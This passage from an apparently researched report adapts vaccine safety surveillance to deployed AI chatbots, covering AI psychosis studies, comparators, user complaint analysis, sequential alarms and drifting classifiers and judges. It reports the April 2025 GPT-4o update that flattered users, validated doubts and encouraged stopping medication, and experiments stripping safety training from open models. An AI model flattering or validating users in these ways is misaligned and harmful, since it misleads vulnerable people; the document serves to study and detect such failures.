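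OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases and that its estimates may change materially, but it gives no error rates. If its method caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 other users, the true share would be 0.022%, or about 180,000 people.

To show that a chatbot caused any excess, researchers would need evidence that the illness came after heavy use and that similar people who used the chatbot less, or used a different version, became ill less often. Without that evidence, confounding by indication can explain almost any association, because people who are already unwell seek out chatbots for support. In the survey of young Americans, 27.7% of those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of all respondents.

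Studies since then have counted cases but have not established what caused them. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. In 28 patients (0.013%), the notes described chatbot use that had worsened psychosis. According to Fortune (2026), a team at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbots.

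| Source | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, messages | 0.01% | All ChatGPT messages, with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI, users | 0.07% | Active users in one week, with the same signs |
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Mental health patients over 40 months, with psychosis that chatbot use worsened |
| Danish records | 0.07% | Mental health patients, with any possible harm from chatbots |

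Bergson and colleagues say that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the percentages are similar only by coincidence, because they measure different things and have different denominators. Theirs is a share of patients over 40 months whose clinicians asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer, while OpenAI's is a share of users or messages in a single week, whatever the cause of the illness.

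In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. This could be because people early in a psychotic illness are especially vulnerable, or because clinicians ask more about possible triggers in a first episode. Reviewers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

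The researchers note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, though they say their design cannot establish causation. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would be expected if cases were spread evenly. But by then far more people were using chatbots and more clinicians had heard of AI psychosis, which could also explain the excess. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar rise over time in Danish records, with the same possible explanations.

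*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 29 articles on people who use chatbots for mental health support. It classifies only one as an experiment and 18 as tests of how chatbots respond to set questions or invented cases.

### Choosing a comparator

The previous version is the easiest comparator for a new version, but it has the same weaknesses as historical rates in vaccine studies. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in their user feedback data, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to the models, because the kinds of people who send feedback may also have changed.

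A model's overall failure rate can change because its users change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 10,000 conversations about health and in 1 of every 10,000 others. If health conversations grow from 1% to 3% of the total, the overall failure rate rises by about 17%. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose one test for whether the inputs have changed and another for whether performance has dropped by more than a margin chosen in advance. They wrote about models that predict diagnoses, not chatbots, and they note that the correct answers needed for the second test often arrive late or never. In the example, comparing health conversations only with other health conversations removes the misleading rise. This doesn't help when users change how they write,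 which Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect them to do as they gain experience with a model.

A developer can avoid these problems by randomly assigning each user to the old or the new version during the same weeks. The two groups then have the same mix of illnesses, seasons and news stories, apart from chance. This is a large advantage over vaccine surveillance, which can only approximate random assignment with matched controls and propensity scores. A developer would need about 1.9 million users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in a weekly rate of 0.07%, in a single test at the 5% level. The two groups together would be under 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

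Each user has to be assigned to one model version, since a harm that builds up over weeks can't be traced to a version if the user's conversations go to different ones. The assignment also has to be random. OpenAI now sends sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which is sensible, but the safer models then receive the users at highest risk. Comparing raw rates would therefore show more signs of crisis on the safer models, a bias called confounding by indication. Analysts can correct this by counting each user under the version originally assigned.

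Randomly assigning users to one of two chatbot versions compares the versions only with each other, so if both make users ill at the same rate, the comparison will show no difference. Measuring the total effect would require a group without the chatbot, or at least with a limited version of it. The version may also affect which users are counted as having an adverse event. A model trained to ask distressed users directly about suicide will get more explicit answers, so the classifier will flag more of its users even if it helps them.

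A third possible comparator is the same user at other times, which is easy to apply with logs. It works well for sudden failures, such as an agent that starts deleting files after a tool update, but poorly for psychosis, because illness can increase use. In the collection of 185 reports, 15.7% mentioned lost sleep and 13.0% compulsive chatbot use. Someone who becomes manic and stays up all night typing will have their heaviest use around the start of the illness, even if the chatbot did not contribute to it.

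Developers can also give two versions of a model the same input, which has no equivalent in medicine. When OpenAI had clinicians compare responses from GPT-5 and GPT-4o to difficult mental health conversations, the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 (n = 677). The comparison is well controlled, but it covers only the model's next response, and in real use a different response leads to a different conversation.

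### Negative controls for a model update

Negative controls are harder to find for an AI model than for a vaccine because retraining may change any kind of output. An update meant to reduce flattery may also change the rate of arithmetic errors, so those errors are a poor control for it.

Events in users' own lives make better controls. An analyst could count users who mention a toothache, a parking ticket or a broken boiler in their first message, before the model has replied. A model update should not affect these counts, so if a classifier finds 10% more toothaches after the update, either the users or the classifier has changed. For a narrower change, the controls can be failures that the change could not cause. An update to the web browsing tool should not affect tasks that never use it, and a new system prompt for one customer should not affect the others. In a random split, a developer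 can also divide some users between two identical copies of the same version. Any consistent difference between the copies must come from the method.

The calibration used for vaccines then applies directly. Suppose that 50 such controls show before-and-after ratios centered on 1.10, and that the logarithms of these ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1 beyond chance variation. Suppose also that signs of psychosis rise by 25% after the update, with a standard error of 0.05 on the logarithm. An uncalibrated test gives a p-value of about 4 in a million, but the calibrated test gives 0.13, so the rise would be weak evidence against the new version.

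A model that asks more questions about suicide may draw out more signs of suicide risk, which biases the count. Counting toothaches would not reveal this bias, because the model does not ask more questions about teeth. To avoid the bias, the analyst can count only signs that appear before the model first raises the subject of suicide.

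## Disproportionality in user reports about AI

A developer's classifiers find only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to define. Users come across others, and some users complain. Their complaints are the AI equivalent of the spontaneous reports that drug regulators screen, but analysts can screen them the same way only if somebody collects them in a suitable form.

### Incident catalogues and report databases

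The best-known public collections of AI failures catalogue notable events. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from outsiders, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news headlines worldwide. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the entries are typically news events and can involve any AI system. One entry describes New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software, but it doesn't include how often the software picks out the wrong person.

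Disproportionality analysis would not work on such a catalogue. Suppose that 6 of the 20 entries about one chatbot concern suicide, compared with 50 of the 1,000 entries about all other systems. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is then 6. That figure mostly reflects what journalists choose to cover, since they usually report a suicide but not a wrong dose of cough medicine. One entry may also represent a single victim or thousands.

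People who report to FAERS are selective too, but each report concerns one patient and a named drug, and reports on all drugs come through the same channel. If doctors report rashes half as often as they should for every drug, the error largely cancels out of the PRR, but a catalogue of news stories lacks this consistency.

Dai and colleagues propose a system closer to VAERS, called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a named AI system report their own experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A complaint database that lacks the last two steps can achieve little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends by analyzing the complaints together,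 but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted.

### Testing whether a group is over-represented

A database of complaints about one AI system contains no other products for comparison. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) instead compare groups of the system's users, testing whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the users. If 10% of users are over 65 and 17.5% of the reports come from them, the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

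The factor equals the number of reports per user in the group, divided by the number of reports per user overall. Reports per user, in turn, equal the risk of harm times the number of reports per harm. Therefore

over-representation = relative risk × (the group's reports per harm ÷ all users' reports per harm)

The relative risk here compares the group with the average user, not with people who don't use the product. The last factor measures over-reporting. Nobody can observe it in the database, but an analyst may be willing to assume that it is no higher than some number b. If the group is over-represented by at least a factor β, then

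relative risk ≥ β / b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4. For example, if a million users suffer 4,000 harms and report 10% of them, there are 400 reports. The 100,000 users over 65 send 70 of these reports. They report 12.5% of their harms, so they suffered 560. Their risk is therefore 0.56%, which is 1.4 times the average of 0.4%.

The conclusion depends heavily on b. If older users might be twice as likely as the average user to report a harm, the bound falls to 0.875, so the same 70 reports are compatible with a below-average risk.

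Since reports arrive one at a time, the test also has to allow for repeated checks. Dai and colleagues recommend a version that works like a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group were over-represented by a factor of exactly β. If the true factor is lower, the stake tends to shrink. If the true factor is β or less, the probability that the stake ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, flagging a group when its stake reaches 290 therefore keeps the total chance of a false flag to at most 10%.

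For example, suppose young men are 8% of vaccinated people and β is 2, so the fair share is 16%. At the largest bet the method allows, a report from a young man multiplies the stake by 1.84, and any other report multiplies it by 0.84. If 40% of reports come from young men, the stake typically passes 290 after about 41 reports. The real test takes somewhat longer because it starts with no bet and adjusts the bet based on the data.

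### Myocarditis reports in VAERS

Dai and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of any false flag. The betting test flagged two groups of young men and boys:

| β | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (March 23, 2021) | 241 reports (May 8) |
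| 2.5 | 69 reports (March 28) | 259 reports (May 11) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (April 5) | 302 reports (May 15) |

The counts include myocarditis reports from everyone, not only the group in question. The test would have flagged the boys later than the men, partly because the FDA did not authorize a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May 10. VAERS actually showed an excess among people aged 16 to 24 on May 24, two months after the test would have flagged the men.

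The date also depended on the order in which the reports happened to arrive. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in only about 80 of those orders.

The researchers who ran the replay already knew to study myocarditis. They suggest that case studies from early 2021 would have pointed to it, which is plausible because Israel's health ministry had begun asking hospitals for cases in February. An analyst with no suspicion would have had to search many conditions. With 1,000 conditions and 29 groups, the stake would have to reach 290,000, and the invented example would need about 90 reports instead of 41. This is a modest delay, but the analyst would also have to look into every other flag.

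Dai and colleagues also had to estimate the group shares, by multiplying vaccination rates that the government published separately for age and sex. This assumes that men make up the same share of vaccinated people at every age. Many of the young adults vaccinated early in 2021 were probably health workers, who are mostly women. If so, young men's true share of vaccinated people was lower than the estimate, and the test flagged them later than it should have.

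A more basic problem is that myocarditis is more common in young men even without a vaccine. If their background rate were three times the average, a harmless vaccine would produce an over-representation of about 3, and the test would eventually flag them at β = 2. An analyst therefore needs a background rate, as well as the flag, to show that the vaccine is responsible. One could replace young men's share of vaccinated people with their share of the cases expected without a vaccine. Dai and colleagues say their algorithms could use such a baseline, but that the analysis of what a flag implies when reporting rates differ would have to be redone.

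The same problem would arise with a chatbot. If young adults sent twice their share of reports about mental health crises, this could be because such crises are more common at that age.

### How far reporting can vary between groups

Dai and colleagues also tested the method on about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. The harm they were looking for was being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated who would complain.

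Even when every refused applicant complained, one of the 115 groups sent 2.3 times as many reports per real harm as the average, because many of its refusals had gone to people with poor finances, who also complained. When applicants with worse finances were more likely to complain, the highest figure was 2.7. An analyst who had assumed b = 1.25 would have been badly wrong.

At β = 1.6 and b = 2.7, the formula guarantees only a relative risk of 0.59, which is too low to show that a flagged group faces elevated risk. At that setting, the groups flagged first by a faster but less strict version of the test had an average relative risk of 1.05, or almost no added risk, compared with 1.71 for the betting test. A stricter β requires more reports. When the applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to complain, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average number of reports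 needed from 638 to more than 16,000.

An AI developer may be able to measure over-reporting, at least for failures that are visible in its logs. Reviewers could find 200 failures in a random sample of tasks from each of two groups of users, then count how many led to a complaint. If one group complained about 10 failures and the other about 5, the first group reports failures twice as readily. This is impractical for very rare failures, because reviewers would have to read too many tasks to find 200.

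The groups in the test don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest batches of a medicine, and the equivalents for AI would be model versions, languages or tools. But a group that makes up a large share of use can't be very over-represented. A version that handles half of all tasks can be over-represented by a factor of 2 at most, and a version that handles all of them will always have a factor of 1, even if it is dangerous.

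### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, user complaints helped to reveal that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was faulty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished releasing it to all users the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

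OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release checks did not test for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

Some of those results came from ratings, which are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. A new version might raise the share of approving ratings by two percentage points and reinforce a delusion in 1 conversation in 10,000. Even if all of those users disapproved, their ratings would lower that share by only 0.01 points, and many would approve, since people like to hear that they are right. The update had also used approving and disapproving ratings as an additional training signal, and OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy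 in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Complaints worked better because a few users can describe a serious problem in words, whatever the average user thinks. People posted examples online of the model encouraging users to stop taking their medication and validating conspiracy theories. It is uncertain how much the complaints contributed, because OpenAI says it relied on early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", and does not say which came first.

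In their 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues argue that Twitter roughly aggregated user reports, because likes and reposts showed that many people had the same problem. They contrast this with Reddit accounts from about the same time of people who had developed spiritual delusions after long use of ChatGPT. These were individual stories, many weeks old when the update came out, and OpenAI made no comparable public response. The flattery was easy to reverse, was funny in screenshots and affected nearly everyone. A fault that affects only speakers of one language, or that develops over months, is unlikely to go viral.

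A formal test for over-represented groups might not have done better. The flattery affected users of all kinds, and every user had the new version within two days, so no group would have stood out. To detect the problem, the developer would have needed to keep some users on the old version or compare complaints per task with the rate in the weeks before the update.

### What FDA device reports show

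The FDA already receives reports about medical AI products. Its medical device database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE), contains reports from manufacturers, hospitals and others about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI-enabled devices and found 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023.

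Of these reports, 91% concerned malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports about other devices. Only two concerned deaths, and in both cases the family member who called the manufacturer did not blame the device. The FDA designed the categories of death, injury and malfunction for hardware, and a wrong answer from an algorithm fits badly into them.

Two types of product account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319, mostly about misidentification, and a blood sugar meter that works with a phone app accounts for 275, many about wrong readings. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because the database does not show how often people use them, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

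The concentration of reports would also cause severe masking, in which one product's reports hide a signal for another. Suppose a new imaging tool has 40 of the 943 reports and half of them concern wrong results. Suppose also that wrong results account for 90% of the reports about the two dominant products and 10% of the remaining 309. Wrong results then make up 63% of reports about all products except the imaging tool, so the tool's PRR is 0.8, which suggests no problem. Without the two dominant products, its PRR is 5.

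Missing details make the reports harder to check. For AI devices, 32% of reports lack the date of the event and 73% do not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 22% and 43% for devices in general. All 943 AI device reports lack the location of the event.

Most AI medical devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for reports on 903 devices in MAUDE and for safety notices on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. They found MAUDE reports for 52 devices, and 826 had neither a report nor a notice. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and about half of those (22) had neither. The search relied on product and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports.

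A low number of reports is weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that AI devices have lower rates of reported adverse events and recalls than comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or doctors who act on a wrong result from an algorithm may often never learn that it was wrong. The reports also cover both actual and potential harm. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, cites a set of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm.

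### Publicity and unwanted complaints

Complaints about chatbots would be at least as vulnerable to stimulated reporting as reports about drugs. During the GPT-4o episode, some people prompted the model to give absurd or dangerous answers so they could post them. If a popular post leads hundreds more people to complain about flattery, the PRR will jump even though the model has not changed.

After a post publicizes a model's behavior, the developer can draw a random sample of conversations from the days before the post and have people or a classifier look for that behavior. The sample should exclude later conversations, because by then users are provoking the model on purpose. A drug regulator cannot easily find the cases that nobody reported before a drug's risk was publicized.

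Complaints unrelated to safety can dilute those about safety, just as reports of a drug's mild side effects can dilute reports of serious ones. Dai and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that users who send feedback about content moderation often want the system to allow explicit material. Organized groups could also flood a system with complaints, as they already do with reviews of games and films.

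*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that reporting systems for AI start with a narrow list of harms, because overly broad criteria have produced too much noise in other fields. It also recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. But Dai and colleagues value user reports mainly because they reveal problems that nobody anticipated, and a narrow list drawn up in early 2025 might well have left out flattery. Bommasani and colleagues would have agencies review the reports regularly and widen the list, but this helps only if people can already report problems that are not on it. An open category with a free-text box would let them do so, though agencies would have more to read.

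### Who can supply the exposure count

Suppose that two model versions each receive 300 complaints, 30 of them about dangerous medical advice. The PRR is 1, and an outside database of complaints would show no difference between the versions. If the developer knows that users gave the first version 100 million tasks and the second 10 million, it can calculate rates of 0.3 and 3 complaints about medical advice per million tasks. Users of the second version are either suffering more harm or reporting it more often, and either is a reason for the developer to read the transcripts.

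Outsiders usually lack this number. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which major developers scored an average of 15% for information about the use and effects of their models, their lowest average in any area. Developers could publish weekly task counts for each version without revealing any conversations, and outsiders could then calculate the same rates. They would still need to know the makeup of the user population to test whether a group is over-represented, and developers may not know their users' ages or health.

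A developer that monitors its own AI can ignore the results or keep them private. An outside organization can apply public or legal pressure, but often struggles to fund its work over the long term. Dai and colleagues mention, for example, a browser extension for checking Uber drivers' pay that no longer exists.

A business customer may be better placed than either. Dai and colleagues describe a study in which a hospital system collected clinicians' comments about an AI tool that writes up notes from appointments, and found types of error that could affect patient safety. A hospital can count the notes the tool wrote, and it has records of what later happened to the patients.

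## Sequential alarms on AI traffic

Anyone who knows how many tasks a model handled can run the VSD's weekly test, the Poisson MaxSPRT, on the model's failures without changing the formula. But a large AI service produces so much more data than the VSD that the test can detect very small changes, including many unrelated to harm.

### Time to alarm with a perfect detector and a noisy one

Suppose again that users give a model 10 million tasks a day and that one task in a million contains a serious failure, so the developer expects 10 failures a day. The developer tests the running total once a day for 200 days and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over that period.

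The critical value depends on the testing schedule. Kulldorff and Silva give 4.32 for surveillance that ends at 1,000 expected events, but that figure assumes a test after every event, so it is stricter than daily testing requires. The simulation that Schuemie and colleagues use to set critical values works for any schedule. For 200 daily tests, a normal approximation to it gives about 3.6.

If the detector is perfect and failures double to 20 a day, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) after one day is 10 − 20 + 20 × ln 2 = 3.86, just enough to signal. By Kulldorff and Silva's exact figures, with a limit of 200 expected events, a doubled risk triggers a signal after 9.6 expected events on average, which is slightly less than a day here.

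The classifier described earlier catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000. If it replaces the perfect detector, it produces 1,009 flags a day, of which 9 are real. The table shows how quickly the LLR then grows after different changes, and how long it takes to reach 3.6.

| Detector | What changes | Expected flags a day | Flags a day after the change | LLR gained per day | Approximate days to signal |
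|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Real failures double | 10 | 20 | 3.86 | 1 |
| Noisy | Real failures double | 1,009 | 1,018 | 0.040 | 90 |
| Noisy | False flags rise by 1% | 1,009 | 1,019 | 0.049 | 73 |
| Noisy | False flags rise by 10% | 1,009 | 1,109 | 4.80 | 1 |

With the noisy detector, the alarm takes three months to detect a doubling of real failures, and by then there have been about 900 extra failures. A 10% rise in false flags usually sets off the alarm on the first day, and even a 1% rise sets it off sooner than the doubling does. In all three cases the developer sees only that the number of flags has gone up.

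More traffic does not solve this. With 100 million tasks a day, a doubling of real failures would set off the alarm in about nine days, but a rise of only 2.7% in false flags would set it off in one. At any volume, a doubling of real failures adds only 0.9% to the flags from this classifier. Unless the false-flag rate is stable to well within 1%, the alarm will mostly track changes in the classifier.

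The expected count is also a problem, because the Poisson MaxSPRT treats it as exact. A developer that estimates it from 30 days of flags will typically be off by about 6 flags a day through chance alone, and the doubling adds only 9 a day.

A vaccine's risk normally exists from the first dose, but an AI model can start failing on any day. If the perfect detector has run for 100 normal days before failures double, the old data dilute the new, and the alarm takes about nine days instead of one. The noisy detector would probably not signal before the 200 days ended. Restarting the test with every new version helps when the developer knows something changed. For unannounced changes, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends change-point detection, a family of methods for finding when a stream of scores starts to behave differently. In a common version,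 the analyst resets Wald's log-likelihood ratio (LLR) to zero whenever it goes negative, so a long period of normal data cannot delay a later alarm.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is for people to read the flagged transcripts, so that the developer can run the test on confirmed failures. At five minutes each, reading all 1,009 takes 84 hours a day. Reading a random 20% takes 17 hours, but the test then needs about five days instead of one to detect a doubling of real failures. The sample should be a fixed share of the flags, because with a fixed number, a surge of false flags would crowd out real failures and lower the confirmed count.

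A random sample of all tasks is much less useful for rare failures. Reviewers who read 10,000 random tasks a day would find one of these failures every 100 days. The same problem limits the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The method labels a large sample automatically, then uses a small sample with correct labels to estimate and correct the error in the automatic labels. This works whatever the quality of the automatic labels, but the correction is itself uncertain. With 10,000 human-labeled tasks and the classifier above, the correction's chance error would be about 100 times the true failure rate. The method suits common failures, such as wrong answers in 5% of tasks.

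Reading flagged cases also cannot reveal failures that the classifier misses. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% as real failures doubled, the confirmed count would stay at 9. The developer can check for this by regularly inserting known failures into the stream and counting how many the classifier catches.

The second remedy, calibration on negative controls, corrects for drift that the developer cannot identify. Suppose flags for unrelated subjects typically move up or down by 3% from one month to the next. A calibrated test at the 5% level then cannot signal until the flags under study rise by about 5%, however much traffic there is. That is 51 extra flags a day, so real failures would have to reach nearly seven times their normal rate before the test signalled.

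Requiring a minimum effect size has a similar drawback. The developer can signal only if the rate clearly exceeds the expected one by some margin, such as 10%. This prevents alarms over trivial changes, but on raw flags it would hide any rise in real failures smaller than about twelvefold. The rule is sensible for confirmed failures, because a 10% margin there means 10% more harm.

Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions protects better against drift, because the same classifier scans both groups on the same days. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proposes a sequential test for a similar practice in ordinary software, called canary testing, in which engineers give a new release to some users and compare error counts as they arrive. But if each version gets half the traffic, both counts vary by chance and each includes only half the failures it would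 with all the traffic, so detecting the doubling from raw flags takes about a year. The comparison can also mislead if the new model writes in a style that the classifier flags more often.

The last remedy is to run a second analysis before escalating an alarm. Vaccine researchers treat the first test as preliminary. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study that used the MaxSPRT to test 15 outcomes in US children every month, describes the comparison with historical rates as a rapid screening method with limited control for confounding. The Korean study of COVID-19 vaccines ran sensitivity analyses whenever a signal met the threshold.

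An AI developer can keep a day of old transcripts and run the current classifier on them, a check that has no equivalent in medicine. If the classifier used to flag 1,009 of them and now flags 1,109, the classifier has changed, because the transcripts are the same. The check takes one extra day of computing and requires the developer to keep users' conversations for longer. It also can't rule out that an unchanged classifier is making more mistakes, which may happen when users start to write about different things.

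### Tests with no planned end

The MaxSPRT needs a planned end and, for an exact critical value, a planned schedule. Developers often have neither, because a model stays in service until something replaces it. Anytime-valid tests remove these requirements.

These alarms are built on e-values. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains e-values as the results of bets. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. The stake in the betting test on the VAERS myocarditis reports is a running e-value, or e-process. If there is no effect, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst looks and whenever they stop.

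Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process because the analyst chooses the relative risk R in advance. The MaxSPRT uses whichever R fits the data best, which inflates the ratio, so its critical value has to depend on how long the surveillance will last. A third option is to spread the stake over many values of R before seeing the data. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, do this for counts of events. Lindon and Kallus work at Netflix, and their aim was to detect quickly whether a product change brings more crash reports or customer calls. With n events observed and L expected, their e-value is

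M = [φ^φ × Γ(φ + n) / (Γ(φ) × (φ + L)^(φ + n))] × e^L

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The analyst chooses φ in advance. A high φ places most of the stake on relative risks close to 1, and φ = 1 spreads it widely and simplifies the formula to n! × e^L / (1 + L)^(n + 1).

In the flu vaccine surveillance described earlier, 9 seizures had occurred by week 12 against 3.37 expected, which gives M = 4.2. By week 13, 15 had occurred against 4.10 expected, and M was 377, far above the threshold of 20. The test would have signaled in the same week as the MaxSPRT, without requiring a planned end to surveillance.

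Inverting the formula gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses the true value. For week 13, the interval for the relative risk is 1.4 to 7.3. An ordinary 95% interval from the same counts is 2.0 to 6.0, but it is valid only if the analyst checks the data only once.

Ramdas and colleagues note that this freedom may reduce statistical power. In the AI example, the perfect detector would signal on the second day instead of the first. The noisy detector would need about 116 days instead of 90 if the analyst had tuned φ for a change this small, and about 230 days with φ = 1. A developer that monitors 50 failure categories at once can limit the total chance of a false alarm to 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000.

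None of this protects against a wrong expected count. If false flags rise by 10%, the e-value will also pass 20 within days.

### Published sequential tests for AI models

Researchers have published several sequential tests for deployed or changing models. Most hold something constant, such as the prompts or the answers, so that an alarm has fewer possible causes.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives the old and the new model the same prompts. An automatic scorer rates each answer, and a small neural network learns to tell the two sets of scores apart and bets on the difference. An auditor can set a tolerance for small changes. In one experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three small open models, saving 10 altered versions of each. Within 2,000 samples, the test detected almost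 80% of the changes even in the versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer samples to detect larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5%, but the researchers repeated that check only 24 times per model, and even no false alarms in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 12%. The main support for the 5% figure is therefore the mathematical proof.

An outside auditor could run this test through a developer's public interface, because it needs only the model's answers. But the test can detect only changes that appear in answers to the chosen prompts. In the experiment, every prompt gave some information through its toxicity score, whereas a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would almost never appear in 2,000 samples.

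*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies drift in the detector itself. Many companies use one language model, called a judge, to score another's answers, and treat a fall in the average score as a fall in quality. According to Li, the usual way to monitor the judge is to run an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeating it with each new observation. On two sets of stored answers, this practice raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

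Li instead uses 200 answers that people have already rated, and the judge rescores one of them at every fifth step. Since the answers and the human ratings never change, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human ratings. One e-process monitors this gap and a second monitors the product. If both signal at about the same time, the method attributes the signals to the judge. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 steps, with the change at step 300.

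| Change in the judge | Result on the first set of answers | Result on the second set |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of the model replaced it | Detected in 60 of 60 runs | Detected in 50 of 60 runs |
| The same, with only 50 rated answers, one scored every 20 steps | Detected in 4 of 60 runs | Detected in 4 of 60 runs |
| A stricter scoring instruction | Wrongly blamed on the product in 10 of 120 runs | Wrongly blamed on the product in 0 of 120 runs |

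The first two rows only weakly test whether the method identifies the right cause. As Li acknowledges, the newer judge was more lenient, and the product monitor signals only when scores fall. The stricter instruction is a harder test. It lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale in the first set of answers and by up to 0.23 in the second, so a harmless edit to a judge's instructions can look like a serious decline in the product.

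With the extra checking, the whole system cost about 64% as much as having the judge score every answer, and it still missed 17 of 60 real declines in the product on the first set. Monitoring for rare failures would also require a different set of fixed examples, made up of known failures and harmless texts that are hard for the classifier, because two hundred harmless answers would show almost nothing about a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000.

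Two other methods deal with cases where the model or the test keeps changing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) covers models that continue adjusting to incoming data after release. Its method tracks the average error of the current version at each step, and one form of the test does not need correct labels. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor choose each test case based on earlier results, and reports conclusions from as few as 20 observations.

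Twenty observations can be enough to detect a failure only when it is common in the group under test. Suppose the developer claims at least 90% success, and the auditor bets that the true figure is 60%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 4 and each success by two thirds, so 8 failures in 20 cases would multiply it by about 505. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, the auditor would learn nothing from 20 cases unless they already knew what triggers it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that passing such an audit shows that a model is robust only if the auditor's strategy would find an existing failure.

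None of these experiments monitored the live traffic of a commercial chatbot. They show that the statistical methods work when researchers control the change, but not how often real services produce changes that look like harm.

### When failures come in clusters

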